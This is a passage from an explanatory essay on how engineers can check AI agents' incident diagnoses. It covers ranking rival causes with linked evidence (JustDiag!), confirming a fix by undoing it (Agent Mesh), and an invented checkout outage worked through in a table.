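An engineer opening a ticket may have no diagnosis of their own to record, and a forced guess would be of little use. They could instead write down the first thing they would check, which takes less time and could serve much the same purpose. An engineer who has written "look at the latest release" is more likely to notice that the agent never did. An auditor could also use the note to see what the engineer thought before reading the agent's diagnosis.

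### Showing the rival causes

Fok and Weld describe a second maze that is closer to a diagnosis. It has three exits, and the task is to find the one with the shortest route. If an AI draws only the route to its chosen exit, the person can't check the answer from that route, because another exit might be nearer. Fok and Weld predict that drawing the shortest route to each exit would help, though they didn't test this. Similarly, a dead card would explain the warning about mlx5_1, but so would a wrong setting, and an engineer who sees only the case for the dead card can't compare the two explanations.

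*JustDiag!* describes a system that ranks rival causes by the evidence for and against the claims about each one. In each round, its agents judge a new batch of evidence, then a coordinating model ranks the causes again and decides whether to stop.

The system marks a case resolved only if the leading cause has strong support, the agents have checked enough of its claims, no important conflict remains, and no missing evidence could still distinguish it from a rival cause. Otherwise it can mark the case provisionally resolved, request more evidence or mark the case stalled. For a stalled case, it still reports the leading cause, the remaining rivals, the conflicts and a recommended next check.

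In one real incident, a surge of connections coincided with heavy load and slow storage. A version of the system without this record identified the disks as the cause and closed the case. The full system favoured an application overloaded with connections, but it couldn't rule out two other causes, so it stalled and named the evidence that would distinguish them. Bi and colleagues present this as the more responsible result. It is easier to act on, because the engineer gets a specific test to run and doesn't have to search the trace for one.

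In an experiment on ten incidents, Bi and colleagues removed the links to evidence. The score for the final answers fell only from 53.6 to 49.1, while the score for the process fell from 53.8 to 35.4. The diagnoses were nearly as good, but a reviewer would have had much less to check them against. With two candidate causes per incident, the system took about 7 minutes and scored 63.6 for its answers. With four, it took about 20 minutes and scored 53.2. These results are only rough indications because there were only ten incidents.

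Bi and colleagues didn't test whether engineers catch more wrong diagnoses with the system. But the system's objections link to evidence, so they should at least be easier to check than those in the two-sided explanations of exam answers.

### Undoing the fix

For software, the most convincing check is often to change something and see what happens. *Agent Mesh* (Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak, 2026) studies 147 failures on a platform where agents write and repair code. It counts a diagnosis as confirmed only if undoing the fix brings the failure back. Recovery alone isn't enough, since a system can recover for reasons unrelated to the repair.

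In the invented checkout incident, this could settle a dispute between the agent, which blames an overloaded database, and an engineer, who suspects that the latest release leaks connections until all 20 are in use.

| Action | If the database is overloaded | If the release leaks connections |
|---|---|---|
| Move the database to a larger machine | Failures stop | Failures stop, because the move closes all connections, but return once 20 more have leaked |
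| Move it back, with the same traffic | Failures return | Failures don't return at once, because this move closes the connections too |
| Go back to the previous release | Failures continue | Failures stop |
| Reinstall the latest release | No change | Connections fill up and failures return |

After the first action, the agent looks right under either explanation, and a busy team would close the ticket. The second action distinguishes between the two explanations. The last two test the engineer's explanation in the same way. None of the four actions requires reading the agent's reasoning.

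The rule confirms that the fix matters, but not that the diagnosis behind it is complete. Suppose the team raises the limit from 20 connections to 200. The failures stop, and they return when the team restores the old limit, but the leak is still there. A prediction can expose the leak. If the limit was simply too low for normal traffic, the number of connections in use should level off below 200. If the release leaks connections, the number will keep rising. Shaikh and colleagues once predicted the value a failing test would show on its next run. The value then appeared three times, which they consider the strongest confirmation available without a controlled experiment.

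They apply the same principle to automated checks. Each check they add after an incident must fail when they reintroduce the original problem, and they deleted two checks that nothing could make fail. By that standard, `ibv_devinfo` was useless for testing the mlx5_1 card, because it fails in those containers even when the card is healthy.

Measurement also overturned some of the team's own diagnoses. In one incident, a test expected one event but found three, which looked like a service publishing duplicates. The service was working correctly, and the extra events were left over from earlier runs. Shaikh and colleagues don't report how many wrong diagnoses they would have accepted without such checks. They also studied only one platform, which their own team had built and diagnosed, and they confirmed most, but not all, of the fixes by undoing them.

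A team can't always reproduce a failure on purpose. A shop can't break its live checkout to test a diagnosis, so the team needs a test copy that fails in the same way under realistic traffic, and building one may take hours. Physicians can seldom run a comparable test on a patient. When the fault is a wrong setting that takes a minute to change and change back, the test is quicker than reading the trace. But if the fault appears once a month under heavy load, the team may have to make a prediction and wait to see whether it holds.
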